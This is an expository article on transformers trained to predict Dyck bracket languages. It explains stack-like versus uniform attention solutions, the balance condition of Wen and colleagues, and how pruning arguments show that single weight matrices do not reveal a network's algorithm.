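# Multiple solutions in transformers trained on Dyck languages

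## Dyck languages and the attention pattern one expects to find

A Dyck language is a set of bracket strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and the pairs nest without crossing. For example, `[()]` belongs to such a language but `([)]` does not. Dyck languages are named after the German mathematician Walther von Dyck. Computer scientists study them because nesting is their only structure. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language (roughly, any language with a recursive grammar like that of a programming language) can be obtained from a Dyck language by filtering its strings with a finite-state machine and replacing some symbols with others.

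Since about 2020, researchers have trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, to predict brackets. They already know a correct algorithm for this task, so they can inspect a trained network to check whether it uses that algorithm. The textbook algorithm uses a stack, so one might expect the network's attention to show a stack-like pattern. Some trained networks do show this pattern, but others score just as well with attention that looks nothing like a stack. This makes the toy problem a useful test of how much anyone can learn about a network by inspecting its parts.

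### Brackets, depth and the stack

Dyck(k, D) is the set of well-nested strings over k bracket types whose depth never exceeds D. The depth at a position is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to that position.

A stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only, settles membership in a single pass. The parser pushes each opening bracket onto the stack. At a closing bracket it pops the top entry and checks that the two types agree. The string is valid if no check fails and the stack ends up empty. The top entry, or stack top, is the most recently opened bracket that is still unclosed, and it fixes which closing bracket may come next. On `([]{})`, a member of Dyck(3, 2), the parser runs as follows:

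| Symbol read | Stack afterwards | Depth | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | any opening bracket, or `)` |
| `[` | `( [` | 2 | only `]` |
| `]` | `(` | 1 | any opening bracket, or `)` |
| `{` | `( {` | 2 | only `}` |
| `}` | `(` | 1 | any opening bracket, or `)` |
| `)` | empty | 0 | any opening bracket, or the end |

In the third row, the stack top after `]` is `(`, which encloses the finished pair, not `[`, which `]` has just closed.

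With a single bracket type, no stack is needed, since it is enough to check that a running count of unclosed brackets never goes negative and ends at zero. The interesting cases start at k = 2, where counting is no longer enough because the prefixes `([` and `[(` contain the same brackets but allow different closing brackets.

### What a two-layer transformer computes

A transformer assigns a vector to every position in the string and updates those vectors layer by layer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer programs, gives the standard equations, which appear below in slightly simplified notation.

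The input usually opens with a start token, a marker that is not a bracket. Position i receives the vector $x_i = E(w_i) + p_i$, the embedding of its symbol plus an encoding of its position. An attention head multiplies each vector by three matrices to get a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The score between positions i and j is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{m}} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for } j > i,$$

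where m is the number of entries in a query. The minus infinity is the causal mask, which keeps later symbols out of the prediction. A softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j.$$

The table of weights $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention pattern, which researchers plot. If one score in a row far exceeds the rest, the head in effect copies a single value. When that value sits at the top of the stack, the pattern is stack-like. If all the scores in a row are equal, the attention is uniform and the head takes a plain average of the values. Uniform attention can still count. Yang and colleagues give `(` the value +1 and `)` the value −1, so the average at position $i$ equals the depth divided by $i$.

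The network adds the head's output to $x_i$. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, computing $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its output is also added to the stream. Each layer also includes a LayerNorm, whose placement varies between papers. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and rescales the result to a fixed length, keeping only its direction. The second layer repeats these steps with its own matrices. A last matrix and a softmax convert the final vector at position $i$ into probabilities for the symbol at position $i + 1$. In ordinary next-token training, the optimiser adjusts every matrix to make the symbol that follows more probable.

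### Scoring the predictions

In a random bracket string below the maximum depth, the prefix doesn't determine whether the next symbol opens a new bracket, or of which type. But if the next symbol is a closing bracket, the prefix determines its type. Most papers therefore score models on predicting that type, though each does so differently.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures how accurately the network predicts the closing bracket at the end of a prefix from the brackets before it. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) rescales the probabilities of the closing brackets to sum to 1 and counts a prediction as correct only when the right bracket gets more than 0.8. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues,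 2024) takes the most likely closing bracket as the network's prediction and tests only closing brackets at least 10 positions from their opening brackets. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses the same minimum distance.

The percentages therefore can't be compared directly between papers. The chance level also depends on the number of bracket types, because a random guess among the closing brackets is right 50% of the time with two types and 5% of the time with twenty.

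### The pattern in trained networks

The expectation of stack-like attention goes back to Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* They trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer on strings of 2 to 50 symbols, with no explicit cap on depth, and tested them on strings of up to 126 symbols. Their scoring was stricter than any of the schemes above, counting a string as correct only if the network predicted the exact set of legal next symbols at every position.

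They plotted the second layer's attention and found it "virtually hard", meaning that each symbol put almost all its weight on one position, either the last unmatched opening bracket or the start token. In their example `([])`, the symbol `]` puts its weight on `(`, which is the bracket on top of a parser's stack once `]` has closed `[`. Attention to the start token corresponds to an empty stack. In the first layer, the weights were spread almost evenly over the preceding brackets.

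To go beyond individual attention plots, Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote a short program that runs a real stack alongside the network. They called an attention map compatible if, for every closing bracket, at least one head put its largest weight on the true stack top. They left out closing brackets that complete a clause, where the stack is empty. Networks with a start token were perfectly compatible at training lengths and stayed highly compatible on longer strings. Across lengths 50 to 100, the correlation between compatibility and accuracy was about 0.9 or higher.

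That is decent evidence, but it is not conclusive. The measure counts a match in any of four heads and uses only the position of the largest attention weight. A correlation across lengths also does not establish that the network depends on the pattern.

The same paper also contains a counterexample. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a second set of networks without the start token. With two bracket types, these networks reached close-to-perfect accuracy at lengths 40 to 50 with almost zero compatibility, so they were not visibly using a stack. On strings of 76 to 100 symbols, their accuracy fell to 14.52%, against 93.34% for the networks with a start token. Removing the token changes more than the attention pattern, so this gap does not show that the stack-like network found the real solution and the other a fragile substitute. For the string `((()))` without a start token, the vectors entering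 the second layer were nearly identical at every position but the last. The average of three identical brackets is the same as the average of one, so a first layer with nearly uniform attention could do little to distinguish the positions.

### The pattern built by hand

A year later Yao and colleagues showed that weights producing this pattern exist. They bounded the depth because Michael Hahn had proved in 2020 that certain idealised transformers cannot handle Dyck languages of unlimited depth. The bound makes the task only slightly less realistic, since clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep in human language. For every k and D, Yao and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that generates Dyck(k, D), meaning that it gives every legal continuation at least some fixed probability and every illegal one less. The first layer counts depth and the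 second finds the bracket that matches it.

Each position starts with a code for the bracket type, a bit $o_i$ that is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, the position as a fraction $i/n$ of the string length, and two empty slots for the depth. The start token counts as an opening bracket, which shifts every depth up by one. On `([]{})`, with D = 2 and n = 7, the construction gives these numbers:

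| Position | Symbol | Depth, counting the start token | First-layer average | Second layer selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | 1.00 | itself |
| 2 | `(` | 2 | 1.00 | itself |
| 3 | `[` | 3 | 1.00 | itself |
| 4 | `]` | 2 | 0.50 | `(` at 2 |
| 5 | `{` | 3 | 0.60 | itself |
| 6 | `}` | 2 | 0.33 | `(` at 2 |
| 7 | `)` | 1 | 0.14 | start |

The counting head in the first layer sets every query and key to 1, so all scores tie and the attention is uniform. The values are +1 and −1, and the output is the depth $d_i$ divided by i. This is not yet usable, as the first three rows show: three different depths, one average. The fix relies on LayerNorm. Suppose the network also has 1/i available, from another head or from the position encoding. A linear map can then form the two numbers $d_i/i$ and $(D+2-d_i)/i$. Both carry the unwanted factor 1/i, and rescaling to a fixed length removes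 it. What remains is a direction in the plane, at the angle

$$\theta(d) = \arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d}.$$

For D = 2, the depths 1, 2 and 3 become angles of about 18, 45 and 72 degrees. The construction also includes the negatives of both numbers, so subtracting the mean leaves them unchanged. If $u_i$ is the unit vector at the angle for position i, then the dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the depths agree and less than $1 - 1/(10D^2)$ if they differ.

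The second layer's matching head uses the score

$$s_{ij} = 20D^2\, u_i\cdot u_j + 2\,o_j + j/n.$$

The first term is highest when the depths are equal, and a mismatch lowers the score by more than 2 points. The middle term adds 2 points for opening brackets. The last term is at most 1 and breaks ties in favour of the most recent position. The highest score therefore goes to the latest opening bracket at the current depth, which is the top of the stack. For `}` at position 6, the opening `(` at position 2 scores 82.3. The `}` itself scores 80.9 and `]` scores 80.6, because they have the right depth but are closing brackets. The start token, `[` and `{` are at the wrong depth and score below 75. The head copies the vector of `(`, and the feed-forward network identifies its type and allows `)`, plus any opening bracket if the depth permits. At position 7 the head selects the start token instead,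 and the string may end.

The tie-break margin is small, though. At position 5, both `{` and `[` are opening brackets at the right depth, and they score 82.7 and 82.4. A softmax on those raw scores would split the weight about 57 to 43, whereas a stack would read only one bracket. Yao and colleagues use hard attention for this head, so the top score takes all the weight. A softmax comes close to that only when a large factor multiplies every score.

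Yao and colleagues remark that their construction explains what Ebrahimi and colleagues saw. It does match the observed pattern of almost uniform attention in the first layer and nearly hard attention to the stack top in the second. But a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't establish which weights training will find, and the experiments of Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, not attention. Later studies of trained networks provided better support. Friedman and colleagues found that two-layer, one-head networks trained on Dyck(20, 10) resembled the construction, with broad attention in the first layer and a second layer that used depth to find the last unmatched bracket. In similar networks, Sharma and colleagues measured the second-layer attention weight on the stack top at roughly 0.98 to 0.997. These results show that trained networks can learn the expected pattern, but not how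 often they do or whether they must.

### Four ways for two solutions to differ

Two networks that both predict brackets almost perfectly can still differ in their weights, their attention patterns, the algorithm they carry out, and their behavior on strings unlike the training data. Some of these differences matter more than others.

Different weights come almost for free. Reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward network, along with their connections, changes the matrices and leaves the function alone. In the networks of Sharma and colleagues with 64-dimensional vectors, each feed-forward block has 256 hidden units, and the number of possible orderings has 507 digits. Rescaling works too. For a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a, and any positive number c,

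$$a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b) = \frac{a}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w\cdot x + c\,b).$$

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey many such symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives explicit formulas for these two. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that in attention, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key matrix without altering any score. Two networks can therefore differ in every weight and still compute the same function in the same way.

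These relabellings can reorder the heads, but they do not change how much each head attends to each position. If two models' attention patterns still differ after their heads are matched, the difference is more substantial, because information moves between positions differently in the two models. The models can still give the same answer, since the pattern gives only the weight on each position. The output also depends on the values at those positions and on how the feed-forward network transforms their weighted sum.

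Yao and colleagues give a good example of a difference in algorithm. Besides the two-layer network, they build one with D + 1 layers that never counts depth. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched symbol on each side, and adjacent partners cancel. On `([]{})`, the first layer removes `[]` and `{}`, the second removes the outer pair, and a final layer checks that nothing remains. This version recognises finished strings, so it can attend to later symbols as well as earlier ones, but they also adapt it to generation.

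However, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms can count as causally aligned with the same network, meaning that each algorithm's internal states correspond to the network's under intervention. A claim that two networks run different algorithms therefore depends on the standard used to match an algorithm to a network.

Of the four, only behaviour outside the training data can be observed without examining the network's internals. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on Dyck(8, 10) strings of up to 700 symbols with three different position encodings. With at least two layers, all three kinds were near-perfect on new strings of the same lengths. On strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols, only the networks that encoded position as a single fixed number stayed near-perfect. Friedman and colleagues' networks scored perfectly on held-out strings like those in training,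 but only about 75% on strings with deeper nesting. Networks that behave differently on such strings compute different functions, so their weights must differ too. But two networks with different weights, patterns and even algorithms may still agree on every string.

The 2020 observation and the 2021 construction both concern attention patterns. In 2023, Wen and colleagues used a theorem about which attention patterns suffice and a large set of training runs to challenge the idea that an algorithm can be inferred directly from such patterns. They asked whether the stack-like pattern is "the norm or the exception in practice", and whether something fundamental prevents anyone from recovering a transformer's algorithm by looking at individual attention patterns. They also asked whether, if recovery fails, one can still identify properties that predict which of the networks that do well on the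 training distribution will also do well outside it.

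## Proof that very different attention patterns solve the same language

To find out how much attention patterns can vary, Wen and colleagues took two-layer transformers whose first layer already works correctly and worked out which second-layer attention patterns still allow perfect prediction. The patterns only have to satisfy a single equation, which is loose enough to allow uniform attention.

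### A first layer that keeps only type and depth

Wen and colleagues call a first layer minimal if its output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. In `()()`, for example, a minimal first layer gives both copies of `(` the same vector, despite their different positions. Let $b$ stand for a bracket together with its depth, and $e(b)$ for its vector. If $b$ is an opening bracket at depth $d$, its partner $\bar b$ is the closing bracket of the same type at depth $d-1$, since closing a pair lowers the depth by one.

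This is a strong restriction, but Wen and colleagues argue that it helps their case, because if even this narrow family of networks contains many different solutions, a wider family contains at least as many. The argument is right about the number of solutions, but it does not extend to the claim that every solution must obey the equation, which holds only within the family.

The second layer computes its attention output, applies LayerNorm to it, adds the current bracket's own vector and passes the total to a feed-forward network $g$. If $q$ is the current (querying) bracket, the result is

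$$g\Big(\mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_b \alpha(q,b)\,W_V e(b)\Big) + e(q)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over every position up to and including $q$. All the softmax weights in one row share the same denominator, which affects only the length of the sum, so LayerNorm removes it. Each position then contributes

$$u(q,b) = e^{\,s(q,b)}\,v(b), \qquad s(q,b) = (W_Q e(q))\cdot(W_K e(b)),$$

where $v(b)$ is the value vector $W_V e(b)$ with its mean subtracted. The querying bracket comes first in both functions. (The paper swaps the arguments of $u$ from one equation to the next, which makes its proofs harder to follow than they need to be.)

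### The balance condition

The condition concerns closing brackets at depth 1 or more, because those are the positions where the network has to look back. After an opening bracket, the stack top is that bracket itself. After a closing bracket at depth 0, the stack is empty. For every opening bracket $b$ with partner $\bar b$, and for any two closing brackets $q$ and $q'$ at depth 1 or more, the balance condition is

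$$s(q,b) - s(q,\bar b) = s(q',b) - s(q',\bar b).$$

The difference between the attention scores of an opening bracket $b$ and its closing partner $\bar b$, written $a(b)$, must be the same for every querying bracket. Wen and colleagues express this condition as $(e(b)-e(\bar b))^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(e(q)-e(q')) = 0$.

This condition can leave most attention scores free. Dyck(2, 4), the language in the paper's experiments, has 16 combinations of bracket and depth, which form 8 pairs. Six of the combinations are closing brackets at depth 1, 2 or 3. Attention from these six to all 16 combinations gives a table of 96 scores, and the condition imposes 8 × 5 = 40 equations on it. If the query and key matrices are large enough to produce any table, 56 of the 96 scores remain free. The scores for the start token and all scores computed at the other ten combinations also remain free.

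A small example shows why this much freedom does no harm. Take the prefix `([]` with a start token in front. The stack top is `(`, so the network must predict `)` if it predicts a closing bracket at all. Give the start token a value of zero, `(` the value vector $x$ and `[` the value vector $y$. The three networks below distribute the attention of the final `]` quite differently, and each has its own value for `]`:

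| Weight on start | Weight on `(` | Weight on `[` | Weight on `]` | Value of `]` | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $-y$ | $x/4$ |
| 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | $-3y$ | $3x/8$ |
| 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | $-y/3$ | $x/6$ |

In the second row, for example, `[` contributes $3y/8$ and `]` contributes $-3y/8$, which leaves only $3x/8$ from the open bracket. After LayerNorm, all three outputs point in the direction of $x$, so the feed-forward network gets the same input each time. But someone looking at the attention patterns might describe the first as "attends to everything", the second as "attends to opening brackets" and the third as "attends to itself".

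For a single querying bracket, any pattern with positive weights would work in this way. A second querying bracket adds a constraint. In `([]{}`, the final `}` also comes after the finished pair `[]`, and the value of `]` is the same as before. If that value is $-3y$, then `}` must also give `[` three times as much weight as it gives `]`, but the total weight on the pair can be large or small.

### Why perfect prediction requires balance

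Wen and colleagues prove that a network which predicts perfectly at every length must be balanced. The proof resembles the pumping lemma for finite-state machines, in which part of a string is repeated any number of times. Here the repeated part is a matched pair.

Start with two prefixes that end in the same bracket but have different stack tops, such as `([]` and `[[]`. The first needs `)` and the second needs `]`. Now insert $\beta$ copies of `()` after the first bracket of each. Neither stack top changes, so the right answers stay as they were. Because the first layer is minimal, the vectors of the original brackets don't change either. The unnormalised attention outputs at the final `]` therefore become

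$$w + \beta z \quad\text{and}\quad w' + \beta z, \qquad z = u(q,b) + u(q,\bar b),$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are the outputs before the insertion and $z$ is whatever one inserted pair leaves behind.

Suppose $z$ is not zero. As $\beta$ grows, the shared term $\beta z$ dominates $w$ and $w'$, and both outputs approach the direction of $z$. For example, let $w$ and $w'$ have length 1 and let $z$ have length 0.1, all at right angles to each other. The two normalised outputs are then 1.41 apart with no inserted pairs, 0.14 apart with 100 pairs, and 0.014 apart with 1,000 pairs. The feed-forward network is continuous and receives the same $e(q)$ in both cases, so its two predictions converge as well. But the correct predictions stay a fixed distance apart, so at some length the network must get at least one of them wrong, which contradicts the assumption. Hence $z = 0$.

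The rest is algebra. If $z = 0$, then $e^{s(q,b)}v(b) = -e^{s(q,\bar b)}v(\bar b)$. The two value vectors point in opposite directions, and comparing their lengths gives

$$s(q,b) - s(q,\bar b) = \ln\frac{\lVert v(\bar b)\rVert}{\lVert v(b)\rVert}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $q$, which is exactly the balance condition. A pair whose value vectors are both zero contributes nothing whatever its scores are, so the last step needs the theorem's assumption that no such pair exists.

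The same argument applies to any pair at any depth. For a pair that opens at depth 1, the copies go at the start of the string.

### Why balance is enough

Conversely, Wen and colleagues show that any balanced set of scores can be combined with some value matrix and some feed-forward network to make a perfect network. A trained network with balanced scores may still have the wrong value matrix and predict badly.

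The construction generalises the table above. Give each opening bracket $b$ a direction $f_b$ of its own, at right angles to all the others, so that a `(` at depth 1 and a `(` at depth 2 have different directions. Then set

$$v(b) = f_b, \qquad v(\bar b) = -e^{\,a(b)} f_b,$$

and set the start token's value to zero. A value matrix with these outputs exists if the first-layer vectors are linearly independent, since a linear map can send independent vectors anywhere. A matched pair now contributes

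$$\big(e^{s(q,b)} - e^{s(q,\bar b)+a(b)}\big)\,f_b = 0,$$

because $a(b)$ is by definition the difference between the two scores. What survives is one term, $e^{s(q,b)}f_b$, for each bracket that is still open.

So the attention output contains the whole stack and not just its top. On `({[]`, it has a component for `(` at depth 1 and another for `{` at depth 2. The network still has to work out which of these is on top, and that job falls to the feed-forward network. In the construction this network has six layers:

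- The first two read the type and depth of the current bracket, and find which type is open at each depth.
- The next two pick out the entry at the current depth. For `({[]` the current depth is 2, so they pick `{`.
- The last two turn the result into probabilities for the next symbol.

The six layers have width $O(k^2D^2)$. Wen and colleagues say the construction is "likely improvable".

### Uniform attention

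The simplest balanced network sets the second layer's query and key matrices to zero. Every score is then zero, so every gap is zero and the condition holds trivially. Wen and colleagues' first corollary is that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers and no position encoding can generate Dyck(k, D) at any length.

The first layer recovers depth from a plain average, using the same LayerNorm trick as the hand-built network of Yao and colleagues. Unlike in that network, the start token supplies the $1/i$, because its value is +1 in a coordinate reserved for it. Adding the bracket's vector restores the bracket's type, and a feed-forward network then converts each combination of type and depth into a separate code.

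In the second layer, uniform attention amounts to counting. The component along $f_b$ goes up by one when the bracket $b$ opens and down by one when it closes. There are $kD$ such counters, one for each bracket type at each depth, and each is always 0 or 1. At the end of `([]{}`, the counter for `(` at depth 1 is 1 and all the others are 0. The average over six positions is therefore one sixth of the direction for `(`, and LayerNorm restores its length.

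This algorithm is easy to understand, but it can't be read from the attention pattern, which is the same for every string of a given length and would be the same for a network trained on a different task. Wen and colleagues summarize this in the slides for their paper as "balanced != interpretable". They also trained networks with attention fixed to uniform, which reached over 99% accuracy.

Without the start token, Wen and colleagues argue, the network would make the same prediction for a prefix and for that prefix written twice, because an average does not change when every item in it is counted twice. For example, `(` and `((` would produce the same averages in every layer, and so the same prediction. That prediction cannot be right for both in Dyck(k, 2), where a second bracket may open after `(` but the depth limit forces a closing bracket after `((`.

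Hayakawa and Sato (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, encountered the same obstacle in a different way. They show that a transformer without a start token can create a substitute signal that marks the first position, but only for strings whose first two symbols differ, so their proof doesn't cover strings that begin with `((`.

### Strings of finite length

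The first theorem assumes perfect prediction at every length, which no trained network achieves. Wen and colleagues therefore prove an approximate version. Let $S$ be the length of $z$, the residue that one matched pair leaves in the attention output. Let $P$ be the size of the attention output for a short reference prefix, made up of the start token, the open brackets and one final pair. If the network is close enough to optimal on strings of length $N$, then

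$$S \le \frac{C}{N}\,P,$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the depth bound, the remaining error and the steepness of the feed-forward network. Doubling the length halves the imbalance that the network can afford.

The proof reuses the earlier idea with a fixed limit on the feed-forward network's steepness. Two prefixes of length about $N$ can share a long run of matched pairs but have different stack tops, and a near-optimal network must give clearly different predictions for them. Because its steepness is limited, the feed-forward network can do this only if its two inputs are clearly different, so the shared part of the attention output cannot be much larger than $P$. The shared part contains roughly $N/2$ residues, so each can be at most $P/N$ in size, up to a constant factor.

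However, "close enough to optimal" is a very strict condition. The error must be below $(\rho(1-\rho)/k^2)^N$ times a small number, where $\rho$ is the probability that the next bracket opens. (Error here must mean the excess over the lowest possible error, since the next bracket is partly random.) The bound is so small because it has to guarantee a good prediction on even the rarest prefix. The theorem also requires $N > 8D$. For Dyck(2, 4) with $\rho = 0.5$, the two conditions require at least 33 symbols and an excess error below about $10^{-40}$. The training strings in the paper's experiments had fewer than 28 symbols. So the theorem explains why good networks should tend towards balance, but a network can score 97% without meeting the theorem's conditions.

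A second corollary replaces the assumption about steepness with weight decay, a penalty on large weights added to the training objective. The first theorem gives one finite set of weights that is perfect at every length, and the best penalised network can't have larger weights than that, which limits its steepness. For each length, the $C/N$ bound then holds whenever the penalty is weak enough. However, the corollary describes only the best possible network, which training may not reach.

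### Whether stack-like attention is balanced

One might expect stack-like attention to be the model case of a balanced pattern. It is not, at least in the form that Yao and colleagues built. Leave out their small bonus for recent positions, which a minimal first layer cannot supply. The gap between an opening bracket and its partner is then

$$20D^2\big[\cos(\theta_q - \theta_b) - \cos(\theta_q - \theta_{\bar b})\big] + 2,$$

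where each $\theta$ is the angle that encodes a bracket's depth. The gap depends on $\theta_q$, the depth of the querying bracket. For D = 2 this causes no trouble, because all the closing brackets that matter are at depth 1. For D = 3, take a pair that opens at depth 2 and closes back to depth 1. A querying bracket at depth 1 matches the partner's depth, and the mismatch with the opening bracket costs more than the 2-point bonus for being open, so the gap is negative. A querying bracket at depth 2 matches the opening bracket instead, and the gap is more than 4. The condition requires the two gaps to be equal.

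In one balanced version, an opening bracket scores 6 if it is at the querying bracket's depth and 0 otherwise, and the start token scores 0. Each closing bracket scores 3 less than its partner, so every gap is 3. On `([]`, the final `]` puts 99.5% of its weight on `(`, which is a strongly stack-like pattern.

On `()([]`, the same network puts 48.7% of its attention on each of the two copies of `(`. Both copies have the same type and depth, so a minimal first layer gives them the same vector, and neither can receive more than half the weight, whatever the scores. Attention that singles out the stack top on every string therefore needs information about position, and a first layer that supplies it is not minimal. The trained networks in which Sharma and colleagues measured a weight of 0.98 or more on the stack top presumably carry such information, so the theorem does not cover them.

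These networks don't contradict Wen and colleagues, because they give finished pairs almost no weight instead of making them cancel. With softmax, this method weakens as the string gets longer. If the stack top's score is 10 higher than every other position's, it receives 99.6% of the weight among 100 positions but only half among 22,000. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by using hard attention or by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the string.

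### How much the assumptions matter

The theorems use squared error as the training loss, whereas the experiments use cross-entropy, the usual choice. Under cross-entropy, the ideal network would give illegal brackets a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax can do only with infinite weights. Wen and colleagues expect a similar analysis to work if the training targets are smoothed so that no probability is zero, but they do not carry it out. This looks like a minor technical gap.

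LayerNorm is a bigger concern because the first theorem assumes that it rescales every input to full length, however short. Practical versions stop rescaling inputs shorter than a set floor. In the uniform-attention network, a single open bracket produces an output of length $1/n$ on a string of $n$ symbols. With a floor of 0.001, the signal would start to weaken beyond 1,000 symbols.

The position of LayerNorm matters even more. Wen and colleagues normalise the attention output before adding the current bracket's vector, whereas what they call the standard GPT architecture adds the vector first. They acknowledge in an appendix that the sufficiency half of their theorem fails for that architecture. Once the matched pairs cancel, the attention output shrinks towards zero as the string grows, while the current bracket's vector keeps its size, so normalising their sum cannot restore the lost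 signal. Similar balance conditions are still necessary, but they no longer guarantee that a perfect network exists for strings of every length. Up to a fixed length, the signal is small but not zero, and a steep enough feed-forward network could still amplify it.

Some evidence suggests that this detail also matters in practice. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reports experiments with two-layer transformers on bounded Dyck languages. Networks that normalised the output of the attention block performed best on longer strings, and those that normalised only its input performed worst.

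The most interesting objection concerns the feed-forward network, which has six layers in the construction instead of the two in an ordinary transformer layer. The attention does very little, and this unusually powerful network then finds the top of the resulting stack. A sceptic could say that the attention pattern is uninformative only because the feed-forward network does the parsing.

An attention pattern does not show whether the parsing has moved into the feed-forward network. Wen and colleagues note that a transformer layer can switch off its attention by setting its value matrix to zero, so in a deeper model, several ordinary layers in a row could replace one six-layer feed-forward network. But the proof does not establish that uniform attention is enough for a two-layer transformer with ordinary feed-forward networks; the evidence for that comes from training.

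### Other constructions

Hayakawa and Sato's main construction has three layers and needs neither a position encoding nor a bound on depth. The first layer uses the start token to compute each symbol's position, and the second counts depth. The third attends to the latest position at the current depth to fetch the matching closing bracket. This is much closer to a stack than uniform attention is, and it shows that a network can find the top of the stack by attention without position encodings. The proof assumes unlimited numerical precision.

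Uniform attention is unsurprising with one bracket type, because the task requires only counting. Yang and colleagues describe a two-layer network, based on earlier work by Bhattamishra and colleagues, that checks whether a finished string is valid using only uniform attention and no LayerNorm. The first layer computes depth divided by position, and its feed-forward network outputs a positive error wherever that number is negative. The second layer averages the errors. A string is valid if its final depth and average error are both zero. For `())(`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The final depth is zero, but the third position produces an error of 1/3, so the average error is 1/12 and the string fails. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) includes a formal verification of this network.

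| Construction | Language | Layers | Width | Position encoding | Attention in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Dyck(k, D) | 2 | $O(\log k)$ | yes | on the stack top |
| Wen and colleagues | Dyck(k, D) | 2 | $O(k^2D^2)$ | no | any balanced pattern, including uniform |
| Hayakawa and Sato | k types, any depth | 3 | $O(\log k)$ | no | on the latest position at the current depth |
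| Yang and colleagues | one type, any depth | 2 | 4 | no | uniform |

Structured attention allows the network to be narrower. A network that uses attention to find the top of the stack has to carry forward only one bracket's type, and about $\log k$ numbers are enough for that. The network with uniform attention keeps a separate counter for every type at every depth, so its feed-forward layers must be wide enough to process all the counters.

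## Proof that one weight matrix does not reveal what a network does

An attention pattern may not reveal a network's algorithm, and Wen and colleagues argue that weights can mislead too, at least when someone studies one matrix at a time. Unlike the balance condition, this second proof applies to transformers in general, not just those trained on brackets. It builds on earlier work about pruning random networks.

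### Useful networks inside random ones

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero. Engineers usually prune a network after training it, so that it takes less computation to run. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis: a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that would match the full network's accuracy if trained alone.

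Later experiments found subnetworks that need no training. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) describes one case in which a pruned random image-recognition network was as accurate as a smaller network with fully trained weights. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis holds that any sufficiently large random network contains subnetworks like this.

A matrix with a million entries can be pruned in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ ways, so choosing a pruning is itself a kind of training. Finding a good one can be very hard, but the proofs only require that one exists.

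### Building a weight out of random numbers

Suppose the target network multiplies some input by 0.37, and the random network has ten parallel connections available for the job, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1:

0.812, −0.624, 0.451, −0.267, 0.158, −0.943, 0.693, −0.518, −0.085, 0.936

The closest single weight is 0.451, which is off by 0.081. But the network adds up whatever its connections deliver, so pruning can keep several of them:

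$$0.812 + 0.451 - 0.624 - 0.267 = 0.372.$$

That is off by only 0.002. Ten numbers have 1,024 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count, which roughly halves the expected error. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes a number of connections proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whereas finding a single weight that close takes about $1/\varepsilon$ connections. For an error of one in a million, the first method needs a small multiple of 20 connections and the second needs about a million.

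Lueker proved the precise version of this subset-sum argument, and Pensia and colleagues applied it to whole networks. They showed that, with high probability, a random network twice as deep as the target and wider by only a logarithmic factor contains a good approximation of the target. An earlier proof needed a width that grew with the fifth power of the target's width.

The depth doubles because several two-step paths through a hidden layer replace each target connection. Each path contributes the product of its two random weights, and pruning removes some of the paths. The hidden units apply ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, but $wx = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-wx)$, so separate groups of paths can handle the two terms.

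### From one weight to a transformer

Theorem 3 of Wen and colleagues carries the argument over to transformers. The target is any transformer with L layers whose weight matrices never lengthen a vector. The random transformer has 4L layers, with every weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, some pruning of it stays within $\varepsilon$ of the target's output on every input of N positions whose vectors have length at most 1. The sizes are:

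| | Target | Random transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | $L$ | $4L$ |
| Entries in each position's vector | $m$ | $O(m\log(Lm/\delta))$ |
| Entries in a query or key | $m_a$ | $O(m_a L\log\frac{m_a m L N}{\varepsilon\delta})$ |
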